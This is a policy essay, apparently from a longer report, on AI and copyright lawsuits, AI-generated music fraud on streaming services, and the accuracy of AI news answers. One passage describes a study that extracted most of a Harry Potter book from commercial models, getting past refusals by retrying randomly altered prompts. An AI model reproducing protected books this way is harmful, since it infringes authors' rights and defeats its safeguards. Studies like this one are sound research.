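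If owners registered their works in time with the US Copyright Office, a court can award them a sum for each work without proof of their losses. According to Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026), the sum is normally $750 to $30,000, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. The settlement's payment per work is close to the bottom of that range.

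| Sum per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,000, the settlement | About $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the usual maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for deliberate infringement | $72.4 billion |

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April, owners had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 works (91.3%), and the owners of only 1,802 works had withdrawn in time. She rejected complaints that the sum was too small because the writers might have lost at trial, Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the class action, and higher courts might have struck down a verdict of many billions. She awarded the lawyers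 about $101.5 million in fees, rather than the $187.5 million they had requested.

Owners who filed claims will share the unclaimed money. That brings the figure to about $3,127 a work after costs, according to the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation in *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November for the first payments, which cover about 70% of each award. Milan received hers, roughly $2,200 a work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). The rest is due in 2027. In August, two groups of lawyers filed notices of appeal over fees, and one class member filed one over the size of the payments and the books left out. The appeals did not stop the first payments.

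The settlement covers only the listed books, and only Anthropic's copying of them before 25 August 2025. Copyright owners can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic does after that date. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but not any models. One author asked for the models to be deleted too, but Martínez-Olguín rejected the request as beyond the scope of the deal. Anthropic stated that the files from the two pirate libraries were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially, although Alsup had found that it trained some models on parts of them. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying after using pirated books to train Claude, which blurs the case's central distinction between pirating books and training on them.

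### Whether a flood of new books counts as harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued over Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. It found that publishers rarely held the rights for AI training, that authors had no organisation to license their books collectively, and that LibGen already contained most of the books Meta wanted. It gave up on licences and used LibGen's pirated copies.

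In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative. He did not think the pirate source settled whether the copying was fair, because a judge has to decide that before calling it piracy. Yet he expected training without permission to be illegal in many cases, because he gave most weight to the effect on the market.

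Chhabria's theory is called market dilution. Someone who wants a romance or a gardening guide may buy one that a machine wrote in minutes, and that book can take a sale from an existing one without copying a sentence of it. One imitator does little damage, but a model can produce millions of competing books, and authors who earn less have less reason to write. Famous writers would probably keep their readers. Agatha Christie's sales would hold up, in Chhabria's example, but the next Agatha Christie might never sell enough to keep writing. Alsup had dismissed this kind of loss by comparing it to the competition that comes from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because no schoolchild can write countless books with hardly any effort.

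Meta and several law professors replied that competition from books that infringe nothing shouldn't count, because copyright protects an author's words, not her subject or genre. Chhabria answered that the author loses the sale whether or not the competing book infringes, and that models write better competing books because they trained on protected ones.

Future plaintiffs will have to prove that last claim. As Chhabria recognised, the right comparison is with a model trained on other material, such as books whose copyright has expired. If such a model wrote romances that sold nearly as well, novelists would still lose most of the same sales, and the copying would explain little of their loss. If it wrote much worse ones, the developer would owe a good part of its success to the novelists' books. The thirteen authors offered almost no evidence on this, and Meta's expert found no effect on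 their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but his decision binds only those thirteen.

The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, had taken a similar view in May 2025, in the third part of its report on AI. It accepted dilution as a form of market harm but admitted that this was uncharted territory. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair use, but not the commercial use of vast numbers of protected works to produce competing content, especially when the developer had obtained them illegally. The Office and Chhabria differed on licence fees. He refused to count the fees that authors could have charged for training as market harm, because anyone who copies without paying avoids some fee, so counting them would defeat every fair-use defence. The Office would count them wherever a market for such licences exists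 or is likely to develop. Its report doesn't bind judges and was released as a pre-publication version. The Trump administration dismissed the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter, a day after the release, and she challenged the dismissal in court.

Neither ruling has yet gone through an appeal. Anthropic's settlement ended the first case. The authors suing Meta must wait to appeal because Judge Chhabria wants the appeals court to receive the question together with other cases, according to Weld's *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (2026). On 28 October Chhabria also took over three later suits by authors against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). The plaintiffs in those suits know from his first ruling what evidence he found lacking.

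The rest of the original case concerns how Meta downloaded the books. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a user's computer may send pieces of a file to strangers while still downloading the rest. If that happened, Meta may have distributed the books as well as copied them, and the fair-use ruling did not cover distribution. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reported in July that the distribution claim could go ahead. On 19 October another judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved using BitTorrent, after the company described it as a technical choice its engineers made by consensus.

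### Whether a model contains the books

Both American judges relied on the fact that the models had not given readers the authors' text. Courts in Munich and London have had to consider whether a model can itself be an unlawful copy, which depends on whether it has memorised works it was trained on.

Training adjusts a model to predict the next token in a text more accurately. From most books, the model learns only general patterns of language. But if the same passage occurs many times in the data, as lines from a famous novel do on the web, the model may learn to predict it word for word. Researchers measure this memorization by giving the model part of a book and checking whether it continues with the author's own words, as the experts in the Meta case did. Meta's expert got no more than 50 tokens at a time from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens from the Llama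 model that memorized the most in 60% of her tests.

In 2025 a group of computer scientists and lawyers led by A. Feder Cooper published a finer measure of memorisation for open-weight models, which anyone can download. They split each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They did not need to generate any text, because a researcher with the model can read off the probability of each correct token and multiply them. They counted a passage as memorised if the result was above 50%. This is a strict test, since it requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token (0.986^50 is roughly 0.5).

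By this measure, one version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book but only 0.13% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Chhabria's finding that Llama could not reproduce the plaintiffs' books is therefore compatible with its reproducing other authors' books. This variation between books also makes it harder for authors to sue together over memorisation, because a few would have a strong claim and most would have hardly any.

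Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal these probabilities, and they add safeguards. Some of the same researchers tested four such products and reported the results in January 2026. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers tried many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then calculated how much of the book each model had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

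| Model | Had to evade safeguards | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The settings differed from model to model, so the results aren't a ranking, and newer models have replaced all four. But the Claude result matters for *Bartz*, where Alsup relied on Anthropic's filters, because a determined user could get nearly a whole novel out of a model Anthropic was selling when he ruled. Few readers would go to that trouble for a book they can borrow from a library, so the lost sales were probably tiny. The Anthropic settlement still leaves authors free to sue over such output.

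A court in Munich has gone further. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had largely reproduced in answer to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that this was copying even if nobody could point to where a song was stored. It also held that the EU's exception for computer analysis did not cover storing the works in the model, and that OpenAI was responsible for the output, not the users who had asked for it. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which could still be appealed when it was issued.

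A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled on the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, and its claim about output after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining copyright argument was that Stability had in effect imported an infringing copy into Britain by offering the model there. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model had learned from the pictures without storing them. She found only limited infringement of Getty's trademarks, in pictures from early versions that included its watermark. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

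The two courts disagree less than the headlines suggested, because the Munich case involved a chatbot that recited lyrics on request, while Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion kept copies of its photographs. Tests of whether a model can reproduce its training material could therefore decide later cases of this kind. The London case also shows how easily a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, which such tests cannot prevent.

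### What safety methods can do for authors

Developers can use methods from safety work to prevent a model from reproducing books. They can remove duplicate texts before training, train the model to refuse requests for such text, run extraction tests before release, and block answers that match long stretches of a protected work. Meta trained Llama not to repeat its training data, and Chhabria thought this had worked for the plaintiffs' books.

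The best argument for treating copyright infringement as a safety risk is that the public can download models like Llama. A court can make Meta pay an author, but it can't remove her novel from the copies of the model on thousands of private computers. Testing before release is therefore much more useful than a lawsuit afterwards.

The law determines which of these methods is enough. Under Alsup's reasoning, a good filter protects the developer because the public never sees the copied text. If the Munich court is right, a filter isn't enough because the unlawful copy is inside the model, so the developer needs a licence or has to prevent memorisation during training. Filtering copied text also doesn't help a romance writer whose readers switch to new machine-written romances.

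Good records of training data may help authors more than any test. When Anthropic downloaded the pirate libraries, it also took catalogues of titles, authors and book numbers. Lawyers matched these to copyright registrations to draw up a list of 482,460 works and find the owners. A developer that had kept only unlabelled text would have been much harder to sue.

Fear of lawsuits discourages openness about training data, as the 2025 International AI Safety Report warned. Anthropic gave the writers' lawyers a spreadsheet showing which texts it had trained on, then demanded it back. A log at Meta records a decision to avoid torrents once because sharing the files with others would not be legally acceptable, and Entrepreneur Media, a publisher that is also suing, now cites the log against the company. Legislators therefore have to make disclosure compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires every provider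 of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. California has required a similar summary since January 2026. Neither law requires a list of individual books, so authors still can't look up their own.

### The case for leaving it to copyright law

An author who objects to unlicensed training is complaining about consent and payment. A developer can't learn from testing its model whether she would have agreed, or at what price. A licence settles both questions and leaves the model available to everyone else. Chhabria made the related point that a developer that loses in court normally has to pay for permission, and has to stop only if it can't or won't pay.

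Licences for books already exist. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors an optional deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 a title for three years of training, split equally between author and publisher. By that standard the $3,000 in the Anthropic settlement is a small penalty, although it buys no right to train in future. In the Meta case, Hixson disclosed in an order that Meta had licensed content from the broadcaster Fox for training, but he kept the price secret. If a judge ruled that training needs permission, some licensing would therefore already be in place, but a market for books would be slow to build while the rights are spread among individual authors.

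Copyright law also influenced Anthropic before any judge had ruled. Because it worried about legal trouble, the company stopped relying on pirate sites and spent many millions of dollars on printed books. No regulator had tested a model or threatened to block a release. However, authors earn nothing when their books are resold, so Anthropic's lawful purchases paid second-hand dealers more than they paid writers.

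It is less clear whether $1.5 billion will deter other companies. Infobae reports that Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it sold shares to the public, so the settlement cost it 1.6% of that sum. A company that expects to become so valuable may decide that copying first and paying later is worth it. Judges could make that choice less attractive by awarding more for deliberate infringement. They may get the chance, because about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued Anthropic separately. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reported in July that such suits were continuing.

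### Authors the law does not reach

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies but is paying for fewer than half a million works. Duplicates explain part of the difference, and the conditions for joining the class explain most of the rest. A book needed an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent, and its owner must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and, generally, before Anthropic downloaded it. Several Italian publishers objected, as did American authors whose publishers had never registered their books.

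Martínez-Olguín answered that people outside the settlement keep their right to sue, but that right is worth little to most of them. An owner who didn't register in time can't claim the fixed sums and has to prove an actual loss or a share of the infringer's profit. The provable loss from one pirated download may be the price of one book, far less than a lawyer would charge to recover it. Congress could solve this problem by dropping the registration rule for mass copying, but testing AI models wouldn't solve it.

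Authors covered by the settlement don't always get the full amount either. For most books, the default is an equal split with the publisher if the contract is still in force. Bloomsbury expects about $21 million for 14,087 titles, by Writer Beware's calculation. Textbooks have no default split, and *Accord Anthropic* (Gary, 2026) reported in November that textbook authors had complained of some publishers claiming 85% to 95% of the money. Many of the contracts are older than generative AI and don't mention it. An author with one textbook may have to spend more on a lawyer than she could win, while a publisher can spread its legal costs over thousands of titles. These are contract disputes, and collective bargaining or a standard clause on AI would help more than anything a developer could do.

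Copyright cases are also slow. The first payments in *Bartz* came 27 months after the writers sued and more than five years after Mann downloaded LibGen. That was quick for a case of its size. Kadrey and his fellow authors sued in 2023 and were still collecting evidence in October 2026. A safety regulator could act before a model's release, but it would have to know which copying was lawful, and the courts have not agreed on that. Delay also does less harm in a copyright case than with a dangerous model, because a court can add interest to a late payment.

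The hardest objection is that many writers may lose income even if nobody infringes their rights. If a developer trained a model only on books it had bought or licensed, a novelist whose readers switched to machine-written fiction would have no claim under Alsup's reasoning. The market dilution argument would help her only if the developer had copied her books without a licence. It wouldn't help writers who haven't yet published a book, because they have no copyright for a developer to infringe.

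Other policies can help these writers because they don't depend on proof of copying. Britain pays authors a few pence each time a public library lends one of their books, up to a yearly limit. Germany and France add a charge to devices that can copy protected works, and collecting societies share out the money. Legislators could put a similar charge on AI services and reserve part of it for new writers. They would have to decide how large the charge should be and who deserves a share, which are ordinary questions for cultural policy.

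Booksellers can also limit the flood of new titles, which gives up much less than withholding a model. In September 2023 Amazon limited people who self-publish e-books through its service to three new titles a day, which still allows each of them more than a thousand a year.

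## AI-made music and AI news answers

Amazon limits new e-books but leaves readers to sort through whatever still gets published, while some music services go further. Deezer, a Paris-based streaming company, scans new tracks for signs that AI made them, labels the ones it catches and stops recommending them. Deezer can protect musicians from much of the damage because it decides what to promote and whom to pay. News publishers have no such control over the AI assistants that summarise their reporting, sometimes wrongly, and keep readers from visiting their sites.

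### Songs that hardly anyone plays

Wendel announced in October, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Early in 2025 the figure was around 10,000, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*. Generators such as Suno and Udio turn a short description into a finished song, so one person can upload hundreds.

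These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. Up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, played by bots to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across Deezer's whole catalogue.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the small share of listening to the company's refusal to recommend AI tracks. So the figure can't show how many people would listen to AI music if a service promoted it like any other music.

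### Detection, labels and recommendations

AI music generators leave traces in the sound that people usually can't hear and that real recordings rarely contain. Deezer's software looks for these traces, which differ between generators, so it can also identify which generator made a song. Deezer can extend the software to a new generator once it has examples of that generator's output, and says it has made progress on detecting AI music without such examples.

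By Deezer's own figures, the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 uploads of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag up to nine human ones. Nine a day would be more than 3,000 a year, and the musicians who made them would lose recommendations. Deezer labels albums rather than single tracks to reduce such errors. The error rates may get worse, because anyone using AI music for fraud has a reason to learn how to remove the traces the software detects.

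Deezer has labelled AI music since June 2025. It excludes detected tracks from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and by August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million. In July it announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months. It plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets users hide AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results.

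Listeners can't easily tell AI music from human music by ear. In a 2025 survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to do so in a test with two AI songs and one real one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a second survey, from November 2026, in which 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October brought at least one such track with them. These are different groups of people, and one track in a large collection doesn't mean much, but many listeners are probably mistaken about what they play. In the November survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, including songs made only partly with AI. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it gains if they take these results seriously.

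Its competitors have chosen different rules, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*, Spider's Web's *Deezer wprowadza cudowny przycisk. Poprosimy na Spotify* (2026) and The Decoder.

| Service | Treatment of AI music |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Detects and labels it; does not recommend it; pays nothing for fraudulent streams |
| Spotify | Marks profiles of invented artists; does not recommend them unless the user follows them |
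| TIDAL | Labels fully AI-generated tracks; pays no royalties for them |
| Apple Music | Relies on record labels and distributors to declare AI use |
| Bandcamp | Bans AI-generated music |

Spotify's "AI Persona" badge concerns the artist's identity rather than how the music was made, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). It would apparently apply to an invented band but not to a real singer who generates every song. The record industry's trade bodies are campaigning for two standard labels, "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", but artists, record labels and distributors would apply them voluntarily, so people uploading songs for fraud are unlikely to use them.

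These services sort music by who or what made it, or by whether real people are listening to it, so none of them has to judge whether a song is good.

### What fraud takes from a royalty pool

Streaming services commonly pool a share of their income and divide it according to how often each track is played, so a fake stream takes money from every musician on the service. Suppose the pool is €100 million, 2% of streams are of AI tracks, and 85% of those streams are fraudulent. If the service removed none of the fraudulent streams, the fraudsters would receive €1.7 million (85% of €2 million).

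| Recipient | Nothing removed | Fraudulent AI streams removed |
|---|---|---|
| Human musicians | €98.0 million | €99.7 million |
| AI tracks that people chose to play | €0.3 million | €0.3 million |
| Fraudsters | €1.7 million | Nothing |

Deezer removes fraudulent streams before it divides the money, so the first column shows what would happen without that step. The result also depends on the assumed AI share of streams and the assumed share of fraud. The diverted sum would be €0.85 million if AI tracks made up 1% of streams and €2.55 million if they made up 3%, and 85% is the highest share of fraud that Deezer reports.

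Each musician loses little. If the pool pays half a cent per stream, a song with a million streams earns €5,000. Removing the fraudulent AI streams would raise that to about €5,086. An €86 loss isn't worth hiring a lawyer over, so individual lawsuits are a poor remedy, whereas the service can correct every payment at once.

Most of the fraud on Deezer doesn't involve AI music. If 8 in every 100 streams are fraudulent and 1.7 of those are of AI tracks, the other 6.3 are of human-made ones. But AI makes fraud easier to hide. A billion fake plays of ten songs would attract attention, but spread over 200,000 songs they come to only 5,000 each. A North Carolina man pleaded guilty to a scheme like this, in which he used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected more than $8 million in royalties.

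The companies that make the generators can see when one account produces thousands of songs a week, and they could limit that account or put a hidden mark in every song. This is the best argument for a safety measure, and it resembles the case for having chatbot developers look out for scams. But a song made for fraud can be identical to one made for a birthday party, and only the streaming service can see the fake listening and withhold the money.

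Musicians worry about legitimate competition from AI as well as fraud. The international confederation of authors' societies, CISAC, commissioned a study which estimated that AI would put nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028, up to €4 billion. That forecast includes legitimate competition, the market dilution that Judge Chhabria described for books. This competition is still tiny on Deezer, where AI tracks that people really play make up about 0.3% of streams in the example. It could be larger on a service that recommends AI tracks, and rules against fraud would not reduce it.

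### How the broadcasters tested news answers

In news, the quality of the output matters more. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest test of how AI assistants answer questions about current affairs. The BBC led the test, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, in 14 languages.

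They chose 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from copying their sites but lifted the blocks for the test.

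Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged whether each answer was accurate, cited sources that supported its claims, separated opinion from fact, added a slant to the broadcaster's reporting, and gave enough context. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

| Fault | Share of answers with a significant fault |
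|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% includes correct answers that cited pages that didn't support them, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Such unsupported citations were the most common fault. Gemini raised the total a great deal, with significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had significant accuracy faults in 18% to 22% of their answers.

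In late May 2025, three assistants still named Pope Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April, and one of them also gave the date of his death. Perplexity made up words and attributed them to a trade union in a Birmingham bin strike. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant fault in the quotations.

The judges rated the answers blind, but they worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences, which is a reason for caution. The questions were not designed to trip the assistants up. Because the project was large, the questions also had to be chosen well in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hardest for assistants.

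### Whether the answers have improved

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The comparison is rough. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first test and free versions of all four in the second, which probably understates the improvement. The second test also asked about slower-moving topics, which may exaggerate it.

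The models have changed a great deal since mid-2025, so those figures can't describe the assistants of December 2026. The EBU was still citing them in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results, which a press research body presented in January.

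The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, and published the results as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established false claims, as TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports, but the same chatbot could give a correct answer one day and an outdated one the next. When asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. In mid-September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

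Two tests of chatbots' election answers before the American midterms in November 2026 produced very different error rates, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026). Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found a factual error in nearly 40% of answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good used real voters' questions and found a clear error in 5.1%, although 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. News reports didn't explain how Forum AI scored the answers. A regulator would have to choose a test method before setting a maximum error rate, because the choice of questions and scoring can change the error rate severalfold.

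Assistants should also be compared with what people would use instead. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

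### Fewer visits to the original report

Publishers object to accurate summaries as well as false ones, because either can replace a visit to their sites. The evidence on how many visits they have lost is patchier than the evidence on errors.

According to BBC/EBU, the Financial Times reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving through search engines. That figure comes from one newspaper in 2025, and AI summaries may not explain all of the fall. Google decides which searches get an AI answer and doesn't say how often it provides one. Markowska cites experts who think AI answers may appear in an average of 20% of searches, and in nearly 50% on some subjects.

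Surveys show that few people check the sources of AI news answers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarises the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7%. In the same report, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. These are shares of all respondents, and far more people use search engines than chatbots for news, so the gap overstates how much less often chatbot users click through. According to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

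In Britain, 21% of adults had used AI for news in the previous month, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news*. But only 1% of people in the Reuters survey called chatbots their main source of news, so chatbots are unlikely to have caused most of the loss so far. Summaries inside search engines could matter more, because they reach people who never decided to use AI.

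Losing search visits can lead to further losses. Suppose a regional news site gets 10 million visits a year, 4 million of them from search, and earns €500,000, or €50 per 1,000 visits. If search visits fall by 25%, it loses a million visits and €50,000, roughly the cost of one reporter. If it then cuts a reporter who wrote a tenth of its stories, and visits fall in proportion, it loses another 900,000 visits and €45,000, nearly the cost of a second reporter.

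Loyal subscribers who come directly to the site slow this down, and publicly funded broadcasters depend less on visits. But AI summaries could still damage those broadcasters' reputations. In BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, even though the newsroom hadn't written the summary.

The AI companies would eventually suffer too, because an assistant can't summarise a council meeting that no reporter attended. But no single company has much reason to pay for the reporter, since its competitors could use the same article.

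### Where each fault can be fixed

These problems start at different points, and few remedies work on more than one of them.

| Where the fault lies | Example | Remedy | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Confident guess at an unknown fact | Training and tests that reward admitting doubt | Developer |
| Product | Invented quotation; link to an irrelevant page | Checks against live sources; clear links | Company that runs the assistant |
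| Platform | AI answer placed above the report it uses | Fair ranking; a separate right to refuse AI summaries | Search engine; competition authority |
| Market | Less income for reporting | Payment by AI companies; public money | Government; publishers together |

An error comes from the model itself when it fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible guess. The broadcasters' report cites OpenAI research that found common training methods and tests reward guessing, much as a multiple-choice exam does when it has no penalty for wrong answers. Across the study, assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Developers could score "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer.

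Other errors come from how a company uses the model. One of Gemini's answers presented a joke from a French satirical programme as serious news, which better selection of sources could have prevented. A chatbot and a search summary can run on the same family of models, as Google's do, so the weaker results of search summaries in the NPR test are probably due in part to how the product uses the model.

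Making AI news summaries more accurate may not bring readers back to publishers' sites, and could reduce visits further. An accurate summary can still reduce publishers' income, just as a self-driving truck that never crashes can still reduce drivers' income.

### The case for media and competition law

Publishers therefore need remedies that work even when the AI answer is correct. They are in a weak position to negotiate them, because a newspaper that stops a search company from using its articles in AI answers may also lose its place in the search results. The first draft of the EU's code of practice tried to remove this risk.

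Competition authorities could prevent this by requiring a dominant search engine to let publishers keep their articles out of AI summaries without losing their place in the ordinary results. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can enforce special duties on Google's search engine, and British law lets the Competition and Markets Authority set rules of conduct for the most powerful technology companies. Neither authority would need to measure how often the summaries are wrong. The hard questions would be how far the company's market power lets it dictate terms and what a fair price for the articles would be.

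A right to refuse might not help a small publisher much if it acts alone. If a search engine can write its summary from a rival's article, refusing only sends the reader elsewhere. Publishers would do better to negotiate together, as songwriters do through collecting societies, although competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Public money could pay for local reporting without negotiation, but a government that funds newspapers may be tempted to influence them.

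The BBC and EBU want publishers to have more control over how their work is used, and want AI answers to include prominent links in an agreed format. They also want policymakers to consider making trusted public broadcasters easier to find in AI answers. Smaller and newer outlets might reasonably object to a regulator supporting the broadcasters' ranking. In a policy brief on Google's AI summaries, the think tank "interface" also calls for governments to rebalance power between AI companies and the news sector, but notes that AI could make news more engaging and verify facts across several sources.

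The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it. This would help a music service like Deezer, which could read the mark instead of searching for traces of AI generation, as long as the mark survived editing and the song came from a company that obeyed the law. Marking does much less for news answers, since people who ask a chatbot already know that a machine wrote the reply. It also doesn't show whether the reply is true or provide money for reporting.

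### Unreliable answers as a safety defect

The case for treating wrong answers as a safety matter is clearest when people act on them and can't undo the result. Forum AI asked Gemini 3.6 Flash for the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. It answered 3 November, which was election day, but the real deadline was a week earlier. A voter who believed it would have lost her vote in that election, which compensation can't restore.

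Competition law would not have helped that voter. The developer could have tested the model on every state's deadlines before the election, or made it send people to the official page. It would have had to do this only once to cover millions of users. People also trust the answers more than the evidence warrants. In the BBC's research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

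At a United Nations meeting in July 2026, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation asked that AI systems affecting children be "demonstrably safe, accurate, and effective" before they reach the market, with the burden of proof on the companies. This request clearly uses the safety framing. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, wants outside evaluation because developers now evaluate their own systems. Her company sells evaluations, but Full Fact, which does not, also argues for independent checks.

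The strongest objection to withholding an assistant until it stops making mistakes is that people could end up worse informed. If chatbots handle foreign propaganda better than search engines do, as the NPR test suggests, a delay would send users back to the weaker source. Testing assistants and publishing the results would avoid this problem. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's protections might have been inactive in part of the election research because the testers used a programming interface. The researchers replied that their own comparison gave similar results both ways. A public testing body could settle such disputes by agreeing with the companies on which version to test.

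These tests concern honest mistakes, not deliberate persuasion, which OpenAI has dropped from its safety framework.

### Who decides what is accurate

Official tests of accuracy run into a free-speech objection, because someone has to decide what the right answer is. That is easy for a ballot deadline. But the broadcasters' 30 questions also included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and the journalists found significant faults other than sourcing in 40% of the replies. Many of those judgements were probably fair, since an answer can present an opinion as fact or leave out essential context. They would be more worrying if a government regulator made them and could fine a company for the wrong answer. A government that disliked criticism could call it inaccurate, and a cautious company might refuse to discuss Orbán at all. Critics of the EU's code feared that its early reference to "loss of trust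 in media" would lead to this kind of caution.

A regulator that approved AI assistants in advance would be judging their answers on every political subject before anyone had read them. Defenders of official standards can answer that courts already decide whether statements are false, for instance in libel cases, but a libel court judges a particular statement after somebody complains.

Checking much of what the broadcasters measured doesn't require that power. An inspector can check whether a quotation appears in the cited article, whether a link leads to a page that supports the claim, and whether the answer gives the date of its information, without taking a side on Orbán. Rules of that kind would have covered the invented union quotation in Birmingham, but they would not have settled whether the replies about Orbán were fair. Readers would still need newspapers and broadcasters that could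 afford to argue about that question.

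## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework

A campaign or a foreign government could use an AI assistant to change voters' minds on purpose, whereas an assistant that gets a ballot deadline wrong misleads them by accident. OpenAI's safety framework once listed persuasion, along with cyberattacks and weapons, as a danger that could stop a model's release. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to rules for customers, investigations of misuse and public policy. Developers rarely stop classing a harm as a safety risk so openly, and experiments published since have tested the reasons OpenAI gave.

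### Four grades of persuasion

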